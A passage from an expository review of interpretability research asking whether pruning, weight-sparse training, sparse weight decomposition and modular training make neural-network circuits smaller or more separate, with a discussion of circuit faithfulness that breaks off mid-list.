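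Pruning didn't make the circuits more separate either. In the dense model, 2.66% of the nodes belonged to at least 90% of the class circuits, about 14 times as many as random circuits of the same sizes would share. Relative to circuit size, this shared part stayed about the same at 70% pruning and grew by about 11% at 90%. Circuits for related classes, such as two mammals, overlapped slightly more than those for unrelated classes, and pruning didn't change this difference.

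The evidence that pruning doesn't shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them, because pruned models are more fragile and may need larger circuits to withstand ablation. After mean ablation of a random 10% of nodes, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models with 70% of their weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. Zhang checked whether fragility explained the larger circuits by replacing removed nodes with their activations on other images, using 20 classes. The distilled model with 70% of its weights removed still needed larger circuits than the dense one, but at 90% there was no clear difference.

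The result also depends on how the search for circuits runs. When the search processed all the images of a class before any others, the 90% distilled model's circuits seemed to be 6.1 points larger than the dense model's. When the same images were shuffled, the difference was 1.46 points. The absolute sizes are even less reliable. Making the penalty on nodes four times stronger cut the dense model's circuits from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%, so the 15% figure depends as much on the search as on the model. But the pruned circuits were larger at all three penalties tested, and in the few settings where they looked smaller, the difference could be due to chance.

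### Repairing a class through its circuit

The finding that pruning leaves circuits the same size would mean little if the circuits were artefacts of the search, so Zhang tested whether the dense model's circuits contain what each class depends on. Zhang used a model pruned to 70% in one step with no recovery training, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. For one class at a time, Zhang restored the old values of some of the missing weights, all of them connecting two nodes in that class's circuit, and measured how much of the drop in the class's log-probability this reversed.

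Restoring these weights recovered 93% of the total accuracy lost to Wanda across the 100 classes, and 81% of that lost to magnitude pruning. On average, they made up about 4% of the weights in the model's blocks. The American alligator class lost the most accuracy, falling from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in its circuit brought it back to 92%.

The controls restored similar numbers of weights from elsewhere:

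- Weights from the circuits of other classes undid at most 42% of the damage.
- Weights between randomly chosen nodes undid at most 22%.
- Weights from outside the circuit, matched by layer and by the score that pruning had given them, undid 8% for Wanda in the strictest version of the test, where restoring exactly as many weights inside the circuit undid 94%.

Zhang tried five ways of choosing the weights that matter for a class by scoring them on images of that class. None did as well, and the best undid only about two-thirds of the damage.

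The dense model therefore already has circuits that are partly specific to their classes. They aren't fully separate, since another class's circuit repairs more than random nodes do, as one would expect if circuits share parts. The test doesn't show that a circuit could work alone, because the rest of the pruned model was still running. Zhang applied the test only to circuits from the dense model, so we can be less certain that circuits found in pruned models contain what their classes depend on.

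In the models that had recovered, classes with larger dense circuits also lost more accuracy at 90% pruning (rank correlation roughly 0.4 to 0.5). But circuit size clearly improved predictions for new classes only with magnitude pruning, so it isn't yet a dependable way to tell which classes pruning will harm.

### Why pruning might leave circuits unchanged

Wanda and magnitude pruning remove weights without regard to which class they serve, so neither favours weights that keep the classes apart. Zhang also hypothesises, more generally, that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. This would fit the results of Clune and colleagues, who got modules from a connection cost but not from frequent deletion.

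Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller in language models trained to be sparse than in dense ones, which seems to support the hypothesis. However, that figure counts connections, and by a similar count Zhang's pruned circuits were up to nine times smaller than the dense ones, even though they had no fewer nodes. The contrast between training and pruning may therefore be weaker than the two headline results suggest.

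Zhang also cites a method that rewrites a trained language model's weights as sparse factors and yields smaller circuits. If that result holds, sparsity imposed after training can simplify circuits when the method can create new units, whereas pruning keeps the existing ones. Zhang did not train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which would test the hypothesis directly.

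Longer retraining might let a pruned network reorganise itself, but an earlier experiment found little sign of this in single units. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed a fifth of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network, a procedure known as the lottery-ticket method. They then counted how many of 2,048 units (here, channels) responded to a concept that people had labelled in test images, such as a colour or an object.

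The number of interpretable units stayed level until less than about 17% of the weights remained, then declined along with accuracy. Pruning never made more units interpretable. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of these still responded to the same concept. The early training steps before the reset may already have determined much of what each unit would do. This result doesn't settle what happens to circuits, because a network can have the same number of recognisable units and use them in smaller circuits.

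Zhang's measurements of single neurons show why such comparisons need an unpruned control. Neurons in the last block of the dense model separated the classes with a score of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on labels without pruning lowered the score to 0.773. Pruning to 70% and then training the same way lowered it to 0.791. Without the control, this second drop would look like harm from pruning.

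The circuit results come from a single-author preprint on two related models, both trained on labelled photographs. Its margins of error reflect differences between classes, not between repeated runs of pruning. It covers only the removal of individual weights, which leaves every node in place. To recover the shared parts of a task, Patil and colleagues often had to remove whole neurons before pruning connections, so pruning neurons or attention heads might affect circuits differently.

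### One task, two prompts

Studies of dense language models show how separate circuits are before any pruning. When a single task is presented in two ways, the two circuits ought to overlap heavily. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gave Meta's CodeLlama-13B logical expressions to evaluate, such as "(not False) and True". They used two prompts, one that explained the task and one that showed three solved examples.

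Their method, Edge Pruning, trains a mask over this model's connections between components, which number about 3.9 million, and leaves the weights unchanged. It replaces the signal on each removed connection with the signal from a slightly altered expression that has a different answer. The circuit for the instructions had 1,041 connections and the one for the examples had 1,464. They shared 653, whereas two random sets of those sizes would share fewer than one on average.

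| Connections kept | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit (1,041) | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Example circuit (1,464) | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Shared by both (653) | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism explains much of the model's performance in both settings, though each circuit works best with its own prompt. The shared connections make up 63% of the smaller circuit, but the Jaccard index is only

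$$\frac{653}{1{,}041 + 1{,}464 - 653} \approx 0.35.$$

So circuits can largely share a mechanism even when their Jaccard index seems low. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports similar figures for several tasks, with average Jaccard indices between 0.30 and 0.66 for the most important connections in circuits for different variants of the same task. In one case, a circuit found on one variant scored 39% for faithfulness on another variant, whose own circuit scored 93%.

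### Related tasks with shared parts

If circuits were separate modules, one could combine them. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this on a small transformer trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, including copying, repeating, reversing, and swapping the first and last symbols. For each operation, they trained a mask to select which individual neuron activations to keep, and replaced the rest with their mean values (mean ablation).

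Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. This may not be far above chance for the larger circuits. The largest kept 39% of the activations, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of 0.24. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, with indices of 0.36 to 0.42.

Circuits that shared many nodes couldn't necessarily perform each other's tasks. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than others but did worse on other tasks. The repeating circuit could copy with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit couldn't repeat, although repeating a string is copying it twice. Copying had the smallest circuit, and most of it lay inside the others.

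Merging two circuits sometimes produced a new ability. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could copy a string and double its last symbol, but a circuit with the nodes of both did so 78% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity. But adding the swapping circuit's nodes to the reversing circuit reduced its accuracy at reversing strings from 96% to 45%. If the reversing circuit were an independent module, it would keep working when other parts were switched back on. However, the merged circuits used ablation values from only one of the two tasks, which may account for some of the loss.

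### Unrelated tasks

Overlap between unrelated tasks is a bigger problem for the hypothesis than overlap between related tasks, which is expected and may even be useful if the tasks share an operation. Li and Subramani compared six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. They scored each attention head and MLP block by estimating how much the answer would change if its activation were replaced with one from an altered input, and kept the highest-scoring 10%.

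Circuits for two different tasks overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 expected for random circuits that each contain a tenth of the model's components. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

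Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies took shared components as evidence that two tasks share an algorithm. In GPT-2 Medium, for instance, the circuit for supplying the right name in a sentence shared 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for naming the colour of an object. But if every task needs a component, we can't learn anything about a particular task's algorithm from the fact that the component is shared.

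One task, addition, did have components of its own. Removing the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the comparison circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

Individual neurons gave nearly the opposite result. Most pairs of tasks shared almost no neurons in their circuits, and removing a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons in a task's circuit varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for a single example, compared with 89% for heads and blocks. A set of neurons that changes this much can't describe how the model does the task in general. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in one of the models, gave similar results to neurons.

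The method of finding circuits also affected which components they contained more than the task did. When Li and Subramani used two scoring methods on the same task, the resulting circuits of heads and blocks had a Jaccard index of 0.23, less than half the overlap between different tasks under a single method. Overlap figures from different methods therefore aren't comparable.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, report much more separation. They used one of the same scoring methods on five language models, two of which Li and Subramani had also studied. Their tasks included calculating the value of an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3", spelling the expression out in words, choosing a verb to agree with its subject, and working out the structure of a short sentence. The controls separated the form of a question from the ability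 it requires:

- Calculating with numerals and calculating with number words used similar circuits.
- Calculating an expression and spelling out the same expression used different circuits.
- Working out the structure of a sentence used a different circuit from calculating, even when the sentence and the expression had similar structures.

Kisako and colleagues found that arithmetic circuits overlapped little with language circuits and poorly reproduced the models' behaviour on language tasks. They conclude that the models organise circuits by ability.

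The two findings may be compatible, because Kisako and colleagues counted connections and Li and Subramani counted components. Suppose two tasks both use blocks $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. One sends information from $A$ to $B$ and from $C$ to $D$, and the other from $A$ to $C$ and from $B$ to $D$. Their circuits share all four blocks but no connections. The choice of tasks could also explain part of the difference, since grammar and arithmetic may have less in common than some of the tasks Li and Subramani compared. But if tasks connect the same blocks in different ways, someone studying arithmetic could trace its connections separately and would still have to understand blocks that also process grammar.

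## Networks trained to be sparse or modular

Pruning did not shrink the circuits in Zhang's vision transformers, but a network trained with few connections might arrange its computation differently. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models this way and found some circuits small enough to draw in full.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2 that learn to predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily from 100% over the first half of training, reaching about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The limit also applies to the biases and the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the residual stream. A milder limit allows about a quarter of the activations to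 be nonzero.

This resembles the gradual pruning that Filan and colleagues used, except that these models lose weights from the start of training. A zeroed weight can also return, because the training algorithm still computes an update for it at every step and restores it if the update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight being kept. Gao and colleagues found that a gradual schedule helped, but some schedules that removed weights rapidly in the first few steps reached a similar final loss, so a long dense phase may not be essential.

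The limit is meant to discourage superposition. If a neuron can read from only a few channels of the residual stream, the model performs worse when it spreads one concept over many of them. One part of the model stays dense, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the last token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise which token usually follows which.

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes its predictions less accurate. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and more accurate predictions.

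### Circuits for twenty tasks

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model must choose whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must choose whether a loop that began with "for" or "while" continues with "in" or a colon. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of roughly 86% on the right answer. Each node in a circuit is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or the point where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. A connection is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

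The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. The ratio was similar at every level of task performance. The circuits were also necessary, because ablating only their few nodes badly damaged performance.

However, this ratio counts connections, so, as with Zhang's pruned circuits, it can't show on its own that the sparse model uses fewer parts. Two other results make this more likely:

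- When the researchers widened a sparse model without adding nonzero weights, its circuits shrank, although the network as a whole had as many connections as before.
- The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes, whereas Zhang's average circuit in the dense vision transformer had about 11,000. Recognising an alligator is much harder than matching a quotation mark, so this comparison is only a rough indication.

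### How the model closes a string

A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark and has to close with the same kind. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 9 connections and works in two steps.

The first step happens at the opening quotation mark, where two neurons in the first MLP block each produce a signal in a separate residual channel. One signal is positive for both single and double marks, so it indicates that a string has opened. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it indicates the type of mark.

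The second step happens at the end of the string, where an attention head in layer 10 retrieves the type. In an attention head, each earlier token $t$ has a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the current token has a query $q$. The head outputs a weighted average of the values, with most of the weight on tokens whose keys match the query:

$$\text{output} = \sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q k_s}}.$$

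Here the key comes from the channel that detects a mark and the value from the channel that records its type. The query is a positive constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $q = 1$, the key is 6 at the opening mark, and it is 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 9} \approx 0.98$$

of the weight, so the output is almost exactly that token's value. A positive output favours a closing double mark and a negative one favours a single mark.

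The researchers checked that the query is constant by fixing it on all kinds of code from the training data. Loss rose by 0.000026 per token, less than a fifth of the increase from setting the query to zero. They say they are confident the model closes strings this way on the task's examples, though their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

### Two less tidy circuits

The circuit for closing lists must detect whether the current list is inside another one. An opening bracket produces a signal, and a head in layer 2 averages that signal over all the tokens so far. A head in layer 4 classifies the list as nested if the average is high enough.

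Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones because it counts opening brackets by averaging over tokens. A flat list with one opening bracket among ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two among ten has an average of 0.2, so a threshold between these values separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and it looks flat. The full model did fail on long nested lists. It also mistook a flat list for a nested one when a comment before the list contained an unmatched bracket. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in much the same way.

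A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, another head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

The three circuits differ in how connected they are to the rest of the model. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections in all, compared with 100 for the seven attention channels that track the variable's type. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283, and another 59 components that the simplified description leaves out have 1,217 more. The string-closing circuit is the only one the researchers were optimistic about understanding without examples of its task. They had chosen all three because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work, including removing leftover nodes by hand.

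So weight-sparse training can produce parts with a small interface, but it doesn't do so reliably even for simple tasks.

### Whether the circuits share nodes

Small circuits can still overlap, and studying one task isn't enough to fully understand a node that several tasks share. Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as disentangled, but their main results measure circuit size, not overlap between tasks. They acknowledge that their model often spreads a concept over several nodes that also serve other functions, especially in more complex tasks, though much less than a dense model does.

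In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) provide a partial measurement. They trained transformers to choose the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The models ranged from dense to 90% sparse, and the sparse ones followed the same training method. Four tasks each needed one rule of logic, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and of q. Five more combined these rules, for example to prove "(p and q) or r".

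If $C$ is the circuit for a combined task and $A_1, A_2, \dots$ are the circuits for the single rules it uses, the share of $C$ that none of them contains is

$$\frac{|C \setminus (A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots)|}{|C|}.$$

In the models that learned the combined tasks best, the circuits for single rules contained an average of 66% of the nodes in the combined circuits for one set of training data and 84% for another. In the other models they contained at least 95%, but those models did poorly on the tests, so their circuits are less informative.

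That much sharing is reasonable when one task includes another. The extra nodes also seem to serve the combined tasks specifically. In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, ablating them lowered accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or above. But when Sheng and Fu compared subsets of the extra nodes with matched nodes from the rest of the circuit, the contrast varied from task to task.

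The overlap figures average over dense and sparse models, so they can't show whether sparsity makes circuits more separate. The tasks were also related by design, so the figures don't show how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. It is also unclear how much of the overlap is due to chance, since several single-rule circuits together could cover a large part of the model.

The same study shows that the way ties are broken can distort measures of overlap. When Sheng and Fu compared the ten most important attention heads in a dense and a sparse model, the Jaccard index was 0.67. However, many heads had equal scores, and the software had broken ties by the order in which the heads were listed. When they broke ties at random instead, the index fell to 0.03.

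### Understanding one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do other things on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested single weights on text representative of the models' full training data. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP blocks of four models, set each one to zero in turn, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. From those places, a language model then wrote up to 100 simple rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

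A good rule should cover the places where the weight matters and leave out the rest. Let $L_0$ be the full model's loss and $L_{\text{off}}$ its loss without the weight. $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss when the weight is active only where the rule holds, and $L_{\text{rest}}$ is the loss when it is active only where the rule doesn't hold. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rest}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}.$$

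The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse, and a weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75. For example, suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If using it only where the rule holds leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If using it only where the rule doesn't hold leaves an increase of 0.0008, inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, so the weight counts as interpretable. The researchers rejected any rule that held at more than half of the positions in the text, to exclude rules that score well by being vague.

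The table shows the percentage of sampled weights that passed. The last column is the strictest, because it requires a reliably high average score across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text the rule came from | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
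| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of these columns. On the strictest test, weights in the sparse story model were about six times as likely to pass as those in its dense counterpart. The models ranked in the same order when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used other language models to write the rules, but the rates on the basic test changed by up to 30 percentage points. The ratio between sparse and dense models is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

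Removing a single weight usually has less effect in a dense model than in a sparse one, which could make the weight's role harder to detect. The researchers therefore compared weights whose removal had similar effects, and still found those in the sparse models more interpretable. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strict test. The dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large, so the comparison is weakest for these weights, although it would be most useful for them.

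One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and each of its nine nonzero incoming weights got its own rule. Some of these weights respond to one-digit numbers and others to two-digit or three-digit numbers. This supports Csordás and colleagues' idea of defining modules by weights instead of neurons.

Even so, 85% of the sampled weights in the best model failed the strict test. Some may have a clear role that the rules could not express, since most rules used one token or its neighbours, and none could track whether a string was still open. Weights that passed aren't fully understood either, because their rules identify where they matter but not what they compute there. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights need no explanation, so most of the parameters in a sparse model count as interpretable. But this would be true of any network with 99% of its weights at zero, however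 hard the rest were to interpret.

### The cost, and a bridge to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this gap arises because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on other work. Better software could narrow the gap, but they argue that no chip could close it, because the chip would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

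The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a leading model this way, and hope instead for a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3 (2020). Studying these models could show which kinds of circuit to look for in dense ones.

Researchers can also train a sparse model to stand in for an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues connected the two with bridges, which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before every attention and MLP block. Training rewarded both accurate translation and good predictions from hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, so the two models had to process information in compatible ways.

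The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. In the first test, the channel encoded the type of quotation mark. Moving it from "double" towards "single" made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In the second, the channel encoded whether a line of code should end in a colon, and changing it had a similar but weaker effect.

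These tests show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model has an equally small circuit. The bridge may map one sparse channel to a pattern across thousands of dense ones. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Splitting a trained model's weights

Sparse training might be unnecessary if one could rewrite a dense model in a sparse form. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, do this by replacing a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones:

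$$W \approx AB.$$

Replacing the original matrix with two matrices, $A$ and $B$, inserts a row of new units between its inputs and outputs. $A$ contains the weights from the inputs to the new units, and $B$ contains the weights from the new units to the outputs. Suppose ten inputs each connect to the same ten outputs with a weight of 1. That takes 100 weights, but one new unit that adds up the inputs and passes the sum to every output needs only 20. Pruning couldn't produce this arrangement, because it can only delete weights between existing units.

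The method looks for the two matrices, $A$ and $B$, that best reproduce the outputs of $W$ on a small sample of real activations, within a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights. No fast algorithm is known for finding the best solution, so the method improves $A$ and $B$ in turn. A researcher can then use the new units as the nodes of a circuit, and score and ablate them as usual.

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix with sparse factors in GPT-2 small and in several larger models, up to one with 27 billion weights. When the replacements predicted text equally well, circuits made from sparse factors generally needed fewer connections than circuits from methods that train new features or components to replace the original computation. Two other ways of splitting the matrix, which reproduced it exactly but left both factors dense, gave circuits with more connections. Part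 of this difference is automatic, as in the comparison between sparse and dense models, because a unit with dense factors connects to nearly everything.

The units are also much less sparse than those in the string-closing circuit. The matrix from GPT-2 small has about 2.36 million weights, and the factors in the main comparison could have half that many. Another experiment used about 767 units per layer. If the main comparison used a similar number, the average unit had about 1,500 connections. A circuit of such units may be smaller than the alternatives but still far too large to inspect by hand.

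The researchers then replaced all 48 matrices in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, leaving about 32% as many nonzero weights as before. The errors added up across layers and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the surviving weights reduced it to 3.44, almost the same as the 3.45 of a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. The rewriting used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.88 billion for the sparse training. But the first figure doesn't include the text GPT-2 was originally trained on, so the method needs less text only when a dense model already exists.

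On two of the four tasks, the two models' circuits were of similar quality for their size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained to be sparse did little or no harm. The rewritten model's circuits were necessary for all four tasks. The comparison has limited bearing on OpenAI's results, because both models kept about a third of their weights, while OpenAI's kept one in 1,000.

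The new units are not necessarily independent modules either. When Yan and colleagues split the matrix that feeds the MLP neurons, the new units interacted, because several of them contribute to the input of the same non-linear neuron. All but a few of the units placed after the neurons were nearly uncorrelated. They caution against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

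### Training a network to form clusters

Sparsity encourages modules only indirectly, and some researchers have trained networks for modularity itself. Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced an early example, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, in 2023. It gives neurons positions in space and penalises long connections, so neurons that work together tend to end up close together. The method applies the connection penalty from the evolution experiments to networks that learn by ordinary training.

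Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, drop the positions and reward clusters directly. They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into $k$ clusters and define clusterability as the share of squared weight that stays inside them:

$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights inside clusters}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}.$$

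Squaring the weights makes large ones count for more. If we treat the unpruned adder's two sums as the clusters and ignore its negligible weights, the six weights of 1 are inside the clusters and the stray weight of 0.2 is outside, so $C = 6/6.04 \approx 0.99$.

A random division into $k$ equal clusters has an average clusterability of $1/k$. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best two-cluster division the researchers found had a clusterability of 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. This agrees with the results of Filan and colleagues.

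The training method adds clusterability to the usual objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda C.$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ is the weight given to clusterability. The researchers fixed the clusters in advance as equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. Starting from clusters found by spectral clustering gave no lasting advantage, presumably because training can move computations into whichever blocks are chosen.

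A one-layer transformer trained with this method learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed third number. It solved the task completely with no weight between clusters in any component. In every layer of GPT-2 small except the first, the matrices that feed the MLP neurons could become more clusterable before performance suffered than the matrices that carry the neurons' output.

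### Smaller circuits without clearer jobs

Golechha and colleagues then removed unnecessary connections to find a circuit for each class in CIFAR-10. The circuits in an ordinary network contained 61% more weights on average than those in a network trained for clusterability.

Unlike the ratio for sparse models, this difference can't come mainly from having fewer connections to count. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters linked different clusters. Removing them all would shrink the network by less than 0.4%, so training must have changed the computation elsewhere too.

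The evidence that the clusters do separate jobs is much weaker, and the paper's account of it changed between versions. The abstract of version 2 claims that the method helps models learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". According to its introduction, clusters in the image classifier specialise in different classes, and a language model often needs only one cluster to answer correctly. Version 3 still reports smaller circuits, and its title still claims that modular training aids interpretability, but it concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

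The later version includes a test on Gemma, a language model from Google, with chemistry questions sorted into categories. Training for clusterability didn't make the clusters specialise in different categories, and it made the model less accurate.

The results for GPT-2 small were more ambiguous. The researchers switched on one of four clusters at a time and checked which examples it could predict. In the model trained for clusterability, most examples could be predicted by only one or two clusters, while in the ordinary model three or four could often predict the same example. This difference could reflect specialisation, but the trained model's clusters may simply be weaker on their own, since none of them could predict 80% of the examples and the ordinary model did much better on this test.

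One likely reason for the lack of specialisation is that so little of the network is divided. In the image classifier, the layers around the clusters remain fully connected, so each cluster can receive information about every class. Béna and Goodman's modules also tended to specialise little unless they had separate inputs and almost no connections between them.

The same problem affects a theoretical argument in the paper. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer, each of which could represent a feature, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Splitting a layer of $n$ neurons into two halves reduces this number from roughly $e^{n}$ to $2e^{n/2}$, ignoring constants, so there should be far fewer directions to search. But this assumes that each feature lies inside one half. If the layers before the split send parts of the same information to both halves, a feature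 can still be spread across the two.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may work at the wrong level of detail, and that future methods could detect a network's subtasks automatically. They also discuss gradient routing, a 2024 method that avoids the problem by having researchers choose in advance which part of the network will learn which task. This can make an ability easier to remove later, but only if the researchers can name the tasks before training starts.

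## Whether a circuit works the same outside its network

Most of the circuits described so far were found by searching for the smallest set of parts that can still do a task after the rest of the network is removed. Such a search selects for small size and, in most cases, correct answers, but not for working the way the full network does, so it can return a circuit that performs well by a different method from the network's. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the experiments of Gao and colleagues on a smaller scale and found several circuits of this kind.

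### What a faithful circuit has to match

A faithful circuit gives the same outputs as the full network, including the network's mistakes. It must also compute them by the same steps, with each node carrying the same information as it does in the full network.

No test of outputs can establish that the steps are the same, even if it covers every possible input. Suppose a network checks whether three inputs, each 0 or 1, are all 1, and does so in two steps:

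$$d = \max(0,\; a + b - 1), \qquad y = \max(0,\; d + c - 1).$$

A single neuron can do the same job:

$$y = \max(0,\; a + b + c - 2).$$

The two-step network and the single neuron agree on all eight inputs. They differ only if we intervene, for example by setting $d$ to 1 while $a$ is 0 and $c$ is 1. The two-step network then outputs 1, but the single neuron has no $d$ to set. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports this kind of substitution in a toy model of Boolean logic. Cross-layer transcoders, which are learned replacements for a model's MLP blocks, turned circuits with several steps into sums of one-step circuits that behaved the same.

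Performance can still expose an unfaithful circuit if the circuit does better than its network, as Zhang's label-trained circuits did.

### Working subnetworks in random networks

A mask can produce a working network even when the original network contains no learned circuit to find. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues left image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only the probability of keeping each weight, much as Csordás and colleagues later did with trained networks. The resulting subnetworks classified up to 65.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

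That figure comes from *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019), which improved on the method. The researchers kept the weights fixed, gave each one a score, and ran the network with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. A weight's score rose if its signal would push the receiving neuron in a direction that reduced the error, even if the weight was switched off, so it could return.

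This procedure extracted a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights from a large network with random weights. The subnetwork classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same accuracy as a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million trained weights. Within each layer of the random network, all the weights had the same size and differed only in sign, so the subnetwork's accuracy came entirely from the choice of which weights to keep.

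This is possible because there are so many subnetworks to choose from. Choosing 30% of 69 million weights takes about 61 million bits, which leaves plenty of room to store what training normally puts into the values of the weights. Choosing a small circuit leaves far less room: 30 nodes out of 10,000, for example, takes about 290 bits. The results on random networks therefore show that a circuit's success at a task can come from the search that found it, but not that small circuits are arbitrary.

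Random networks can also serve as a control. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones, but such a comparison can't show that a particular circuit works the same outside its network.

A commenter on Drori's post objected to using the random-network results at all. The commenter argued that anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that we can still learn something about a screw's purpose from its shape. The objection is reasonable, but we still need a way to tell whether pruning found a circuit that the network uses or one that just happens to perform the task.

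### Repeating the weight-sparse experiments

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on simple stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The three sparse models kept one weight in 64, one in 200 and one in 500, which left them with between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. The circuits were for three tasks:

- Pronoun matching: continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", or the same sentence about Mia with "she".
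- Two names: complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", matching the first name.
- Questions: end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

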